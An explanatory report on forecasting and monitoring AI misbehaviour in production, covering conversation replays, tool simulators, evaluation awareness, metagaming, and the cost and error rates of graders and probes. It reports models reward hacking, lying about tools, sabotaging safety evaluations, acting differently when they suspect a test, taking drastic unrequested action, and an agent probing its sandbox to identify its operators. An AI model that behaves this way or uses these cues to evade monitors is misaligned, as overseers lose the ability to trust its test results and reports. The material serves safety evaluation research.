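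A developer can partly correct for a constant bias by comparing replays of two models. OpenAI's replay of GPT-5.2 estimated a harassment rate of 37.6 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 56.0. The replay of GPT-5.4 estimated 36.5, which is off by a factor of 1.7 if used directly as a forecast. But the two estimates are close, which suggests that the rate will hardly change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's observed rate by 36.5 / 37.6 gives a forecast of about 54, which is off by a factor of 1.2.

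This correction lowers the average error (geometric mean) only from about 1.5 to 1.4 across the nine kinds of content with published figures. It worsens the forecasts for sexual content and non-violent wrongdoing. It also can't help when the environment affects the old and new models differently, as OpenAI's confirmation policy did with GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra.

### A production rate is a moving target

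Behaviour rates change from week to week even when the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared this weekly variation within a single deployment with the change from one model to the next. The weekly variation was larger for the typical behaviour, and the change between models was larger only for the behaviours that varied most.

This comparison doesn't isolate changes in what users asked, because OpenAI also updated system prompts and made other adjustments during each deployment. Whatever the cause, a forecast's accuracy can change from one week to the next. These changes over time also help explain why the previous model's rates were hard to beat, since a behaviour's rate often changes less with a new release than over an ordinary month.

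For the GPT-5.4 forecast, the researchers replayed conversations from 11 December to 31 January, at least 40 days before the production sample in March. They chose a long period to cover more kinds of use and reduce seasonal effects, but they now think the most recent conversations might have worked better. However, fresher conversations would reduce only the error from the inputs, and the largest errors came from the environment.

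### Rare behaviours, missing traffic and mistaken graders

The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's production traffic. The researchers set a detection limit for new kinds of about 2.9 per 100,000 replies, assuming that the audit would notice any behaviour that appeared at least ten times in the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. A behaviour at that limit should appear about 20 times, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were ten such behaviours, the chance that at least one would appear fewer than ten times is at most 5%.

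The calculation is sound if the audit notices everything that appears ten times. The only evidence that it does is one retrospective result, which Williams and colleagues call "limited positive evidence". The same kind of audit, applied to a replay of GPT-5.1, would have found calculator hacking before that model's release. But calculator hacking had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study, so finding it is weak evidence that the audit would notice a behaviour 100 times rarer.

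The limit also applies to the audit after release, which used more conversations than the forecast did. For a replay of 200,000 conversations, about the number available from GPT-5.2, the same rule gives a limit of 10 per 100,000. OpenAI's summary sets the limit lower, saying the method can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a replay of 200,000 messages would contain only one case on average. The researchers suggest that future versions could oversample risky kinds of conversation and then correct for it. This would help with rare failures in situations developers already recognize as risky.

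The study covers only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, OpenAI employees, the API, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file. Both the forecasts and the outcomes leave out this traffic, so even perfect agreement between them would provide no evidence about it. Someone seeking dangerous help has a reason to use a temporary chat or refuse to share data, so the missing conversations may be riskier than those in the study.

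Agreement between the forecast and the rate measured in production also doesn't prove that the graders are right, because the same graders produce both numbers. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies and the graders wrongly flag another 10, so the measured rate is 20. If a new model doubles the true rate to 20, the measured rate rises only to 30, a 1.5-fold increase. A forecast of 30 would match the measured rate exactly but understate how much worse the new model is.

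OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) contains some sign of this problem. It says that removing personal details from conversations may have caused false alarms for fabricated facts, and that the effect may differ between models. Fabricating facts is the behaviour that decided the comparison with GPT-5.2's rates. For misaligned behaviours, the graders also depend on the model revealing its intentions in its reasoning, which future models may not do.

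### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI first published such forecasts as a pilot in March 2026. Its earlier research had suggested that the method could predict very large increases in misbehaviour, but the more thorough test came later. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated that 99.9534% of replies would not violate OpenAI's harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies. OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower, because the estimate left out safeguards other than the model's own training. Williams and colleagues later observed a higher rate, 63.4 per 100,000, although the two figures may come from different procedures. OpenAI said it used the forecasts mainly to check for worrying deterioration, for which a rough estimate may be good enough.

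For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI forecast about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 replies. It called the method "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases. Nobody outside the company can tell how accurate these forecasts were. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) says the company had changed its simulation too much to fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with the outcomes.

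In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.6 Sol, less than a sixth of its earlier forecast for GPT-5.5. But when it compared replays of the two models, it found no significant difference in harassment. Most of the apparent improvement therefore probably comes from a change in how OpenAI measures harassment. Anyone who compared the published forecasts to judge whether the models were getting safer would be misled.

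The newer method has two advantages. OpenAI now compares one replay with another, which cancels some of the bias. It also publishes an estimate of the environment error, made by replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. The median error was 1.2 for disallowed content. Errors were larger for rarer kinds of content, but OpenAI found most of them consistent with chance. For example, if production and the replay each contain about 20 flagged replies, the error from chance alone will be 1.7 or less in nine cases out of ten.

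This is encouraging evidence that OpenAI has improved its replay environment. But it covers disallowed content, whereas the 21-fold error concerned a misuse of tools. It also tests only the environment, not whether the forecast for the new model was right.

OpenAI forecast two statistically significant changes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It expected disallowed sexual content to rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and harmful replies about mental health to fall by roughly 40%. It used a significance threshold of 10% and did not correct for testing several kinds of content at once. At that threshold, about one in ten comparisons will look significant even if nothing has changed.

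As of the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI had published a blind check of its forecasts only for GPT-5.4. No outside group appears to have repeated the study, which would require access to OpenAI's private conversations.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside evaluators could use public conversations instead. WildChat contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, collected by researchers who gave free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their forecasts had an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

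A companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), added two older models and found a wider spread of errors. Sheahan and Carroll call the predictions "surprisingly accurate", and 95% of them fell within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 could therefore correspond to a production rate between about 1 and 110 per 100,000. This is precise enough to tell common behaviours from very rare ones, but not to detect a doubling.

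WildChat can still reveal faults in a particular model. Its chats come from much older models, but GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on them at about the same rate as in production. An outside evaluator might therefore have discovered that behaviour without access to OpenAI's data.

Outside evaluators usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant. But Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding the reasoning roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, where the model presents a doubtful answer as certain. Someone who reads only the final answer has little chance of noticing this.

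These tests probably overstate how accurately an outside evaluator could forecast production behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll generated the replies with the full set of safeguards and sampling software that OpenAI uses in production. An outside evaluator would have to use the API, and differences between the API and the production system would add to the error from using old conversations.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 Thinking as the judge. Eleven of those models also appeared in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents risky test conversations, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. This shows that the two methods measure something similar, but without the other companies' production rates, nobody can check whether either ranking matches what users see. The judge may also favour models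 from its own company, OpenAI. Switching to a second judge hardly changed the order, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

WildChat was least useful for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. Errors for these behaviours were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat contains little that resembles agent work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

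## Tool access and whether a model recognises a test

Agents are harder to test than chatbots because their behaviour depends on the system they work in as well as the conversation. When a coding agent fixes the nightly backup, for example, the result of each command depends on the user's files, services and permissions. To replay that session with a new model, a tester needs all of these as they were at the time.

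A tester can copy the environment, simulate it or connect the agent to the real one. Copying works well for a folder of code, but rarely for a company's email, payment service and customer database. In a simulation, another language model makes up each tool's reply. Real tools don't have to be imitated, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent can't be trained by trial and error on production databases, live websites and financial APIs. Testing an unreleased model on them raises a similar problem because, as Williams and colleagues note, the model could leak data or make damaging changes during the test.

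### OpenAI's tool simulator

Williams and colleagues tried simulation on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using about 120,000 sessions by the company's own employees. GPT-5.4 had handled the original sessions. In the replay, GPT-5.5 took over, and whenever it called a tool, a separate GPT-5.4 model supplied the result. This simulator could consult four sources of information:

- **The original session.** If GPT-5.5 issued the same command as GPT-5.4 had, the simulator could return the same result. For a similar command, it could work out a plausible one.
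- **The codebase as it stood at the time.** The simulator could run a command on this copy and return the true result, provided the command needed no network or other outside service.
- **A database of tool calls and results from other sessions.** This showed what a given tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator could use this to check what a request would probably have returned.

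The original session also records failures, such as a service that was briefly down. According to Williams and colleagues, unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. A simulator whose tools always worked would therefore probably make a model look safer than it is.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the beginning of a session and two possible endings in random order, and asked it to pick the real one. The other ending was simulated. When the simulator had none of the four sources, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each source helped on its own, and combining them helped more.

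A different judge might do better than guessing. The researchers improved the instructions for both the judge and the simulator over eight rounds, but both used GPT-5.4, and a stronger model might notice flaws that GPT-5.4 misses. The sample also covers only sessions for which OpenAI had a full copy of the code, whereas customers' agents may rely on private services that OpenAI can neither copy nor look up.

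The original session is less useful when the new model acts differently from the old one. If GPT-5.5 starts probing a service that GPT-5.4 never touched, the simulator has little information to base its responses on, although this is the kind of new behaviour a safety tester wants to see.

Simulated sessions can also look real and still give the wrong rate of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions and found rates similar to those in real internal traffic. This is encouraging, but it is the easiest case for the simulator, because a model is more likely to repeat its own commands than another model's. They also forecast rates for GPT-5.5, but their paper gives no outcomes to compare with the forecasts.

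### Recognising a test when asked

An implausible tool result may also lead a model to recognise that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, whether or not it changes the model's behaviour. Researchers can study it by asking a model to identify tests, searching its reasoning for remarks about being tested, or altering its suspicion and checking whether its behaviour changes. These methods can give very different results for the same model.

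Williams and colleagues took the first two measurements on GPT-5.2. For the first, a separate GPT-5.2 detector read each whole conversation and labelled it as real use or a test. For the second, a monitor searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. Another monitor searched for metagaming, a broader category covering any reasoning about how someone might grade, reward or oversee the task.

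| Conversations | Detector says "test" | Model states awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT production | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay of production conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (maths) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

Scheming tests check whether a model secretly works against its instructions or overseers, and reward-hacking tests check whether it cheats to get a good score. The detector also recognised 98.9% of one private set of OpenAI tests and 99.5% of another, so keeping a test secret does not make it hard to spot.

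Suppose GPT-5.2 behaved well only in conversations that the detector would label as tests, though nothing in the study suggests that it does. It would pass nearly every traditional test but could misbehave in about 95% of production conversations. A replay would expose this, because the model could misbehave in about 95% of the replayed conversations too. A replay can therefore be informative even when a model is very good at spotting traditional tests.

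The detector's reasoning suggests that it relied mainly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. In the production conversations it mistook for tests, people were mostly trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. The close match between production and the replay is partly a result of the method, since most of the text in a replayed conversation is real and GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. These were also ChatGPT conversations, so the match doesn't show that simulated tools in a long coding session are equally hard to spot.

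A model asked about one conversation at a time can also mistake real use for a test. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate how real a transcript was, and it sometimes confidently labelled genuine coding sessions as tests. OpenAI researchers had used this kind of after-the-fact question in a December 2025 post on production evaluations, an earlier version of the replay method. Kissane and colleagues prefer to show a judge one test transcript and one real one, and measure how often it takes the test for the real one, which they call the realism win rate.

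The researchers measured the realism win rate of tests generated by Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating risky conversations. Each test asked Sonnet 4.5 to fix a program without altering its checks, one of which was impossible to pass. The win rate was 4.6% with Petri's default method and rose to 32.8% when the researchers gave Petri real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to build the tests from. Even then, the judge identified the test about two-thirds of the time.

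### What models state in their reasoning

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats stated awareness as a lower bound on evaluation awareness. It describes the ability to recognise a test when asked as probably closer to an upper bound, because a model that can do so may never have considered the question while working.

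In eight of GPT-5.2's 15 scheming tests, the monitor found no statement of awareness in any of the 250 to 300 runs per test, yet the detector labelled at least 99.6% of the runs in each as tests. The model's average rate of stated awareness, 26.8%, is misleading because about 97% of the runs with stated awareness came from one test, in which the model had a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation. The model stated awareness in 43.7% of that test's runs, which made up more than half of all the scheming runs, so a different mix of tests would have given a very different average.

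Stated awareness can also increase during training that has nothing to do with safety. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined a stage of training for OpenAI's o3 model that aimed only to improve its abilities and came before any safety training. During this stage, stated awareness in alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the wider growth in metagaming, because in a test about falsifying logs, metagaming increased steadily while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length.

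In the same log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs at the end of this stage to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or learned not to state its thoughts about oversight. Only the first explanation would make the drop good evidence about production. In another test, which gave the model a reason to underperform on purpose, both metagaming and misaligned actions became more common.

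The vocabulary of these thoughts can also change. During training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever or whatever might be checking its work, which the researchers noticed only by reading many transcripts. A search for obvious words could miss such remarks. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) relied on a vocabulary search in a study where agents had to work out which of their simulated tools were currently reliable. It found explicit references to a test in none of 35,095 reasoning items from one DeepSeek model and in 37 of 44,240 from Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5. These low counts are weak evidence that the agents believed the tools were real.

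Human reviewers checked flagged production transcripts and confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of OpenAI's sampled internal Codex conversations and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn against comparing these rates between models. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model knew it was in production.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Recognition matters for forecasting only if the model acts on it. Williams and colleagues used monitor models to estimate how much metagaming influenced GPT-5.2's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 50.5 in scheming tests and 72.7 in reward-hacking tests, compared with 0.08 in production. The monitors scored the influence by reading GPT-5.2's reasoning, so the scores don't prove that the reasoning caused the decisions.

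Experiments that change whether a model recognises a test are better evidence. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. Tests would then make a model look safer than it is in production. But *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* found that rewriting test prompts to look more like real use raised refusals by 12.82% and reduced deception in the models tested, by as much as 29.11% in Claude Opus 4.1. The original prompts therefore made the models look less safe than the rewritten ones did.

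In Kissane and colleagues' experiment, the much higher realism win rate did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. But with only 50 tests in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change. The judge still recognised most of the improved tests as tests, and a model might change its behaviour only when it is nearly certain that nobody is testing it.

Making a test more realistic can also change what it tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues had a copy of the tested model criticise each step of a Petri test, and Petri then rewrote the step to look more like real use. The realism win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. Worrying behaviour became more common in Sonnet 4.6 but less common in GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's worrying behaviour in the original tests was drastic action nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator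 when it found wrongdoing and couldn't reach a human. The realistic versions never put it in that position, so the drop doesn't show that GPT-5.5 behaves better when it believes a situation is real.

An evaluator therefore can't assume that awareness always makes test results too optimistic and add a fixed correction. Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test doesn't solve the problem either. For example, a model might state awareness in 20% of runs, recognise the test silently in another 40% and suspect nothing in the rest. If it misbehaves in 10% of the runs where it suspects nothing and never in the others, the test shows a misbehaviour rate of 4%. Discarding the runs with stated awareness raises this to 5%, half the rate the model would show if it never suspected a test.

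### Infrastructure cues and prompt format

Many of the cues that reveal a test are in the prompt. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), a system prompt describing a real deployment lowered the probability that models gave to being in a test, but only to between 15% and 55%. The wording of the other prompts apparently outweighed the explicit claim that the deployment was real. *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* describes an earlier attempt to disguise scheming tests from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in which editing the scenarios brought only modest improvements.

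Some scenarios are suspicious in themselves. Kissane and colleagues tested one in which a model learns that it is about to be shut down and can prevent it. Its realism win rate stayed near 0% even when they added real system prompts, tools and code. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials to the new version raised it to 19.3%. A genuine shutdown alert might look equally suspicious, since the judge also tended to mistake real but harmful conversations for tests.

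The infrastructure can also provide cues, such as failing tools, an empty inbox or an odd username. The UK's AI Security Institute prompted an agent to investigate its sandbox, an isolated test computer. The agent used a username in the network settings to find an employee's full name, and identified the institute's cloud provider from hardware identifiers. When staff tried to close these leaks, the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information. This shows that the cues were available, but not that an agent would look for them unprompted or behave differently after finding them.

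OpenAI's tool simulator most cleanly separates the effect of infrastructure from that of prompt format. Both endings followed the same beginning, so the rise from 11.6% to 49.5% came from better simulated tool results, not a better prompt. Ahlqvist and colleagues similarly started simulated sessions with the first user message from each of 50 real coding sessions. Two of their methods improved realism for most models, but with both methods the win rate stayed below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Because the task was the same as in the real session, much of what made these sessions recognisable as tests must have come later, from the tools or the simulated user.

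Using the real harness doesn't remove all such cues. Ahlqvist and colleagues ran models inside the coding harnesses that customers use, such as Claude Code, while Petri still simulated the tools' replies. This raised Sonnet 4.6's realism win rate from 9% to 21% on a set of risky coding scenarios, but raised GPT-5.5's only from 0.1% to 3%. Stated awareness of being tested hardly changed for any model.

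Kissane and colleagues also looked at the judge's explanations when it correctly identified a test. With real materials, the explanations mentioned a "too clean" session less often but inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because Petri had more detail to keep track of. The researchers relied on these explanations and did not test each cue separately.

None of these studies measures how a failing tool or an empty account, on its own, changes what the agent does. A researcher could test this by taking one realistic session and changing only that detail. They would also need to check that the change doesn't simply make the task harder, because an agent that takes a forbidden shortcut after a tool fails may be reacting to the obstacle, whether or not it suspects a test.

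### The danger of live tools

Connecting an agent to real services instead of simulated ones would remove many of these cues, but its mistakes would then have real consequences. Suppose an agent makes a damaging change in 1 of every 1,000 sessions. A tester would need about 10,000 sessions to see about ten cases, enough for only a rough estimate of the rate. With live tools, those would be real accidents, and there could be more if the test also leaves out production safeguards.

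A tester can also expose real systems by mistake. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had let its models reach real organisations' systems.

Isolating a test completely is safer than allowing read-only access, but it can make the test less realistic. If a sandbox blocks the internet, for example, a routine software download fails, and the agent may take this as a sign of a test or behave differently because it can't finish the job. Read-only access is a compromise, and OpenAI gave it to the simulator instead of the model under test. It prevents changes, but a search request could still carry confidential text to an outside service.

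Live tools also make it more dangerous for an agent to mistake production for a test, because an agent that thinks its tools are simulated might take risks it would otherwise avoid. The GPT-5.2 detector mistook about one in 19 production conversations for tests. If a test environment is realistic, an agent can't reliably tell it from production.

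## What continuous evaluation in production costs

A developer can avoid having to imitate production by evaluating the model there after release, either by sending a fixed set of test prompts through the live service or by grading a sample of users' conversations. Test prompts cost little to run, but they reveal only failures that somebody thought to test for. Graded conversations show how often users encounter a failure, but measuring rare behaviours this way requires hundreds of thousands of conversations, a very accurate grader and permission to process private messages.

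### What each method can find

A fixed test set is good at exposing faults in the serving stack. Suppose a developer sends the same 2,000 harmful requests to the same snapshot every day and uses the same grader. If the share of harmful replies rises by more than chance would explain, the cause must be a change in the stack, such as an edited system prompt, different cache settings or a filter that has stopped running, and not a change in what users ask.

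The test prompts have to take the same path as users' requests, including through any product built around the model. With sticky routing, prompts from one session may all reach the same server, so the tester should open a new session for each prompt and record which servers answered. Even then, a fault in a small group of servers is easy to miss. If the group receives 0.8% of requests, only about 8 of 1,000 test prompts will reach it. The tester can send prompts straight to each group of servers instead, but that skips the router, which may be the faulty part.

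Graded production conversations include what a fixed test set leaves out, such as long sessions, stored memories and requests no tester imagined. They measure r(prod, P), the rate users experience. But when this rate rises, the grades alone don't show whether the stack or the users changed. A developer can often tell by also running a fixed test set. If those results stay the same, a change in users' requests is the more likely explanation.

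A canary release allows a cleaner comparison, because the old and new versions answer similar users on the same days. If their graded rates differ by more than chance would explain, the difference comes from the change itself. But collecting a large enough sample takes longer, because a canary that receives 5% of the traffic answers only one in every 20 requests.

In a shadow deployment, also called duplicated traffic, the developer copies live requests to a new version of the model and records its output, while users still get the old version's reply. This protects users from new faults, but each copied request requires a second model run. The new version also never receives a user's response to its own answer, and a copied agent can't safely edit the user's files a second time. The method suits filters better, because they only classify text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham,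 Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long shadow deployment of a new Anthropic filter on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

Canaries and duplicated traffic both test planned changes, so they will miss a fault that appears after the rollout, for example when load shifts between servers.

### How many replies a comparison takes

Suppose a behaviour occurs at a rate of p₁ in one group of replies and p₂ in another. The groups might be last week's replies and this week's, or an old version and a canary. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs approximately this many replies in each group:

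n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The formula holds for rare behaviours, where the variance of a single reply is close to the rate. The factor 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

Detecting a rise from 10 to 20 per 100,000 takes about 235,000 replies per group. Detecting a smaller rise, from 10 to 12, takes about 4.3 million. For any doubling, the formula reduces to n = 23.5 / p₁, where n is the number of replies per group and p₁ is the starting rate, so detecting a doubling in a behaviour that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many replies.

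A fixed test set needs fewer replies because its prompts make failures common. If the model fails on 1% of them, detecting a doubling of that rate takes about 2,350 replies, a hundredth of the number needed for the rare behaviour. But the developer learns only that something has become worse. A failure rate on hard prompts doesn't convert into a rate for ordinary traffic, as the OpenAI figures for violence and hate showed.

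### The price of grading

The grader is usually another language model, which reads each conversation. If a conversation has 5,000 tokens and the grader costs $2 per million input tokens (an illustrative price), each reading costs one cent. Grading one group of 235,000 replies then costs about $2,350. Williams and colleagues used a separate grading prompt for each of their 20 behaviours, which would raise the cost to about $47,000 per group at the same price.

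Output tokens cost extra, and Williams and colleagues set their graders to high reasoning effort. If each grader wrote 1,000 tokens at $10 per million, another illustrative price, the bill would double. The bill also grows with the length of the conversation, so an agent session of 50,000 tokens costs ten times as much to read. Asking about all 20 behaviours in a single prompt would avoid most of the repeated reading, but the developer would have to check that the grades for each behaviour are as accurate as those from separate prompts.

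Large services run on many groups of servers, or pools, and a fault may affect only one. A developer who grades every week can use last week's sample as the baseline, so each new week adds one group per pool. The table gives the weekly cost of detecting a rise from 10 to 20 per 100,000, before output tokens:

| What the developer compares | Replies graded | One grader | 20 graders |
|---|---|---|---|
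| The whole service | 235,000 | $2,350 | $47,000 |
| 20 pools separately | 4.7 million | $47,000 | $941,000 |
| 20 pools, with a stricter threshold | 9.0 million | $90,000 | $1.8 million |

The last row accounts for false alarms. With 20 comparisons at the 5% level, a developer should expect about one false alarm a week for each behaviour even if nothing is wrong. Lowering the threshold to 0.25% per pool reduces the chance of any false alarm to about 5%, but raises the factor in the formula from 7.84 to about 14.9. Few developers would pay $1.8 million a week for this. Testing the 20 pools with fixed prompts on which the model fails 1% of the time would cost about $9,400 for 20 behaviours at the 5% threshold, plus the cost of generating the replies.

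The comparison also depends on knowing which pool produced each reply. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) names scattered logs as an obstacle to this kind of tracking. The report, written for NIST, the US standards institute, draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants also named cost as a barrier, and some said organisations may avoid monitoring because of it. The report collects opinions and doesn't measure the cost of monitoring.

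### When most flags are wrong

For rare behaviours, even an accurate grader produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of every 100,000 replies are bad and the grader catches 9 of them (90% recall). If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other replies, it adds about 100 false flags, so only about 8% of its flags are correct.

The false flags also make changes harder to detect. If the true rate doubles to 20 per 100,000, flags rise only from 109 to 118 per 100,000. Detecting that rise takes about 2.2 million replies per group, more than nine times as many as with a perfect grader. Running one grader on one group then costs about $22,000 instead of $2,350.

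A false-positive rate of 0.1% may be optimistic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested several Google models as detectors of requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of short attack prompts and wrongly flagged 0.3% of short ordinary ones. If attacks made up 10 of every 100,000 requests and these error rates held in production, about 3% of its flags would be correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrongly flagged 14% of harmless questions about security. These error rates come from test sets of user requests, and the researchers did not grade the model's replies.

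In theory, a developer can subtract the expected false flags. If *m* is the measured rate, *f* the false-positive rate and *r* the recall, then:

true rate = (m − f) / (r − f)

With 109 flags per 100,000, the true rate is 10 per 100,000 if the false-positive rate is 0.1%, but about 21 if it is 0.09%. An error of 0.01 percentage points in the false-positive rate therefore roughly doubles the estimated true rate.

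A safer approach is to check the flags with a better grader or a person. A group of 235,000 replies produces about 256 flags for one behaviour, and a person who spends five minutes on each will need about 21 hours. Checking removes false alarms but can't recover the cases that the first grader missed. To estimate how many it missed, the developer also needs a set of bad replies found by other means. Rao and colleagues list the shortage of reliably labelled production data as a barrier, because such labels are often late, expensive or unavailable.

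### Cheap filters that read everything

Developers can cut costs by running a filter that needs little compute on all traffic and sending only suspicious conversations to a model that needs more. The filters that need the least compute are probes, small classifiers applied to the monitored model's internal activations, which are numbers it already computes while processing text. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter model would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

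Anthropic's newer filter combines a probe with a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe scores every exchange, and during the month on live traffic it passed about 5.5% of them to the classifier. The filter then combined the two scores to decide whether to flag the exchange. Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions of the system, all aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

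| Filter | Compute, relative to the older system | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older system, with separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One larger classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The third system still used a separate model to process all the traffic. That model was about a third the size of the second-stage classifier, but because of the volume it handled, it accounted for about 77% of the system's cost. Replacing it with a probe removed most of that cost.

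*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first generation of classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run Claude. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1% when it protects Claude Opus 4.0. The percentage would be higher for a smaller model, because the same second-stage classifier would use more compute relative to the model it protects.

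The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% is an increase measured on 5,000 conversations, which is only about 19 extra refusals. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the older system refused 0.073% of production queries, so the drop to 0.05% is about a third. Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, whereas the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Some of the refused queries may have been dangerous, so the filter wrongly refused at most 0.05% of traffic.

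Kramár and colleagues say that using a language model to monitor every interaction could double the total cost if the monitor is as capable as the model it monitors. Their combination of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error on test data than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide, so the evidence for the saving is stronger than the evidence for better accuracy. Google has since deployed probes against cyber misuse in Gemini products.

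Staging tests can also fail to predict how a filter behaves in production. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. One standard design missed 9.98% of short attacks but 87.88% of attacks in long prompts. A developer who tested it only on short prompts would have deployed a filter that missed most attacks in long ones. Another design, which combined scores across tokens differently, missed 3.03% of the attacks in long prompts. Training the standard design on long prompts also solved most of the problem, but made training 22 times as expensive.

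A filter of this kind already runs on all traffic, so its flag rate can also serve as an alarm, with no extra grading. If the filter normally flags 0.05% of queries and that rate doubles on one pool, about 47,000 queries per group are enough to detect the change. The alarm covers only the filter's own subject, so a filter for weapons questions won't reveal that an agent has started to lie about its tools.

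### Grading suspicious conversations more often

If the developer grades only the conversations that a filter selects, the estimate will leave out every bad reply that the filter missed. Weighted sampling solves this by grading a large share of the suspicious conversations and a small share of the rest. The developer then gives each bad reply a weight of 1 / π, where π is the chance that the conversation had of being selected:

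estimated rate = (sum of 1 / π over the bad replies found) / (all replies in the traffic)

Suppose a service produces a million replies, of which 100 are bad. A filter marks 55,000 replies as suspicious, including 80 of the bad ones. The developer grades all the suspicious replies and a random tenth of the others, 149,500 in total. A perfect grader would find the 80 bad replies among the suspicious ones and, on average, 2 of the 20 among the rest. Each of those 2 counts as 10 because only a tenth of the rest were graded, so the estimate is 80 + 20 = 100 bad replies, or 10 per 100,000. Without this weighting, the developer would divide 82 by 149,500 and get about 55 per 100,000.

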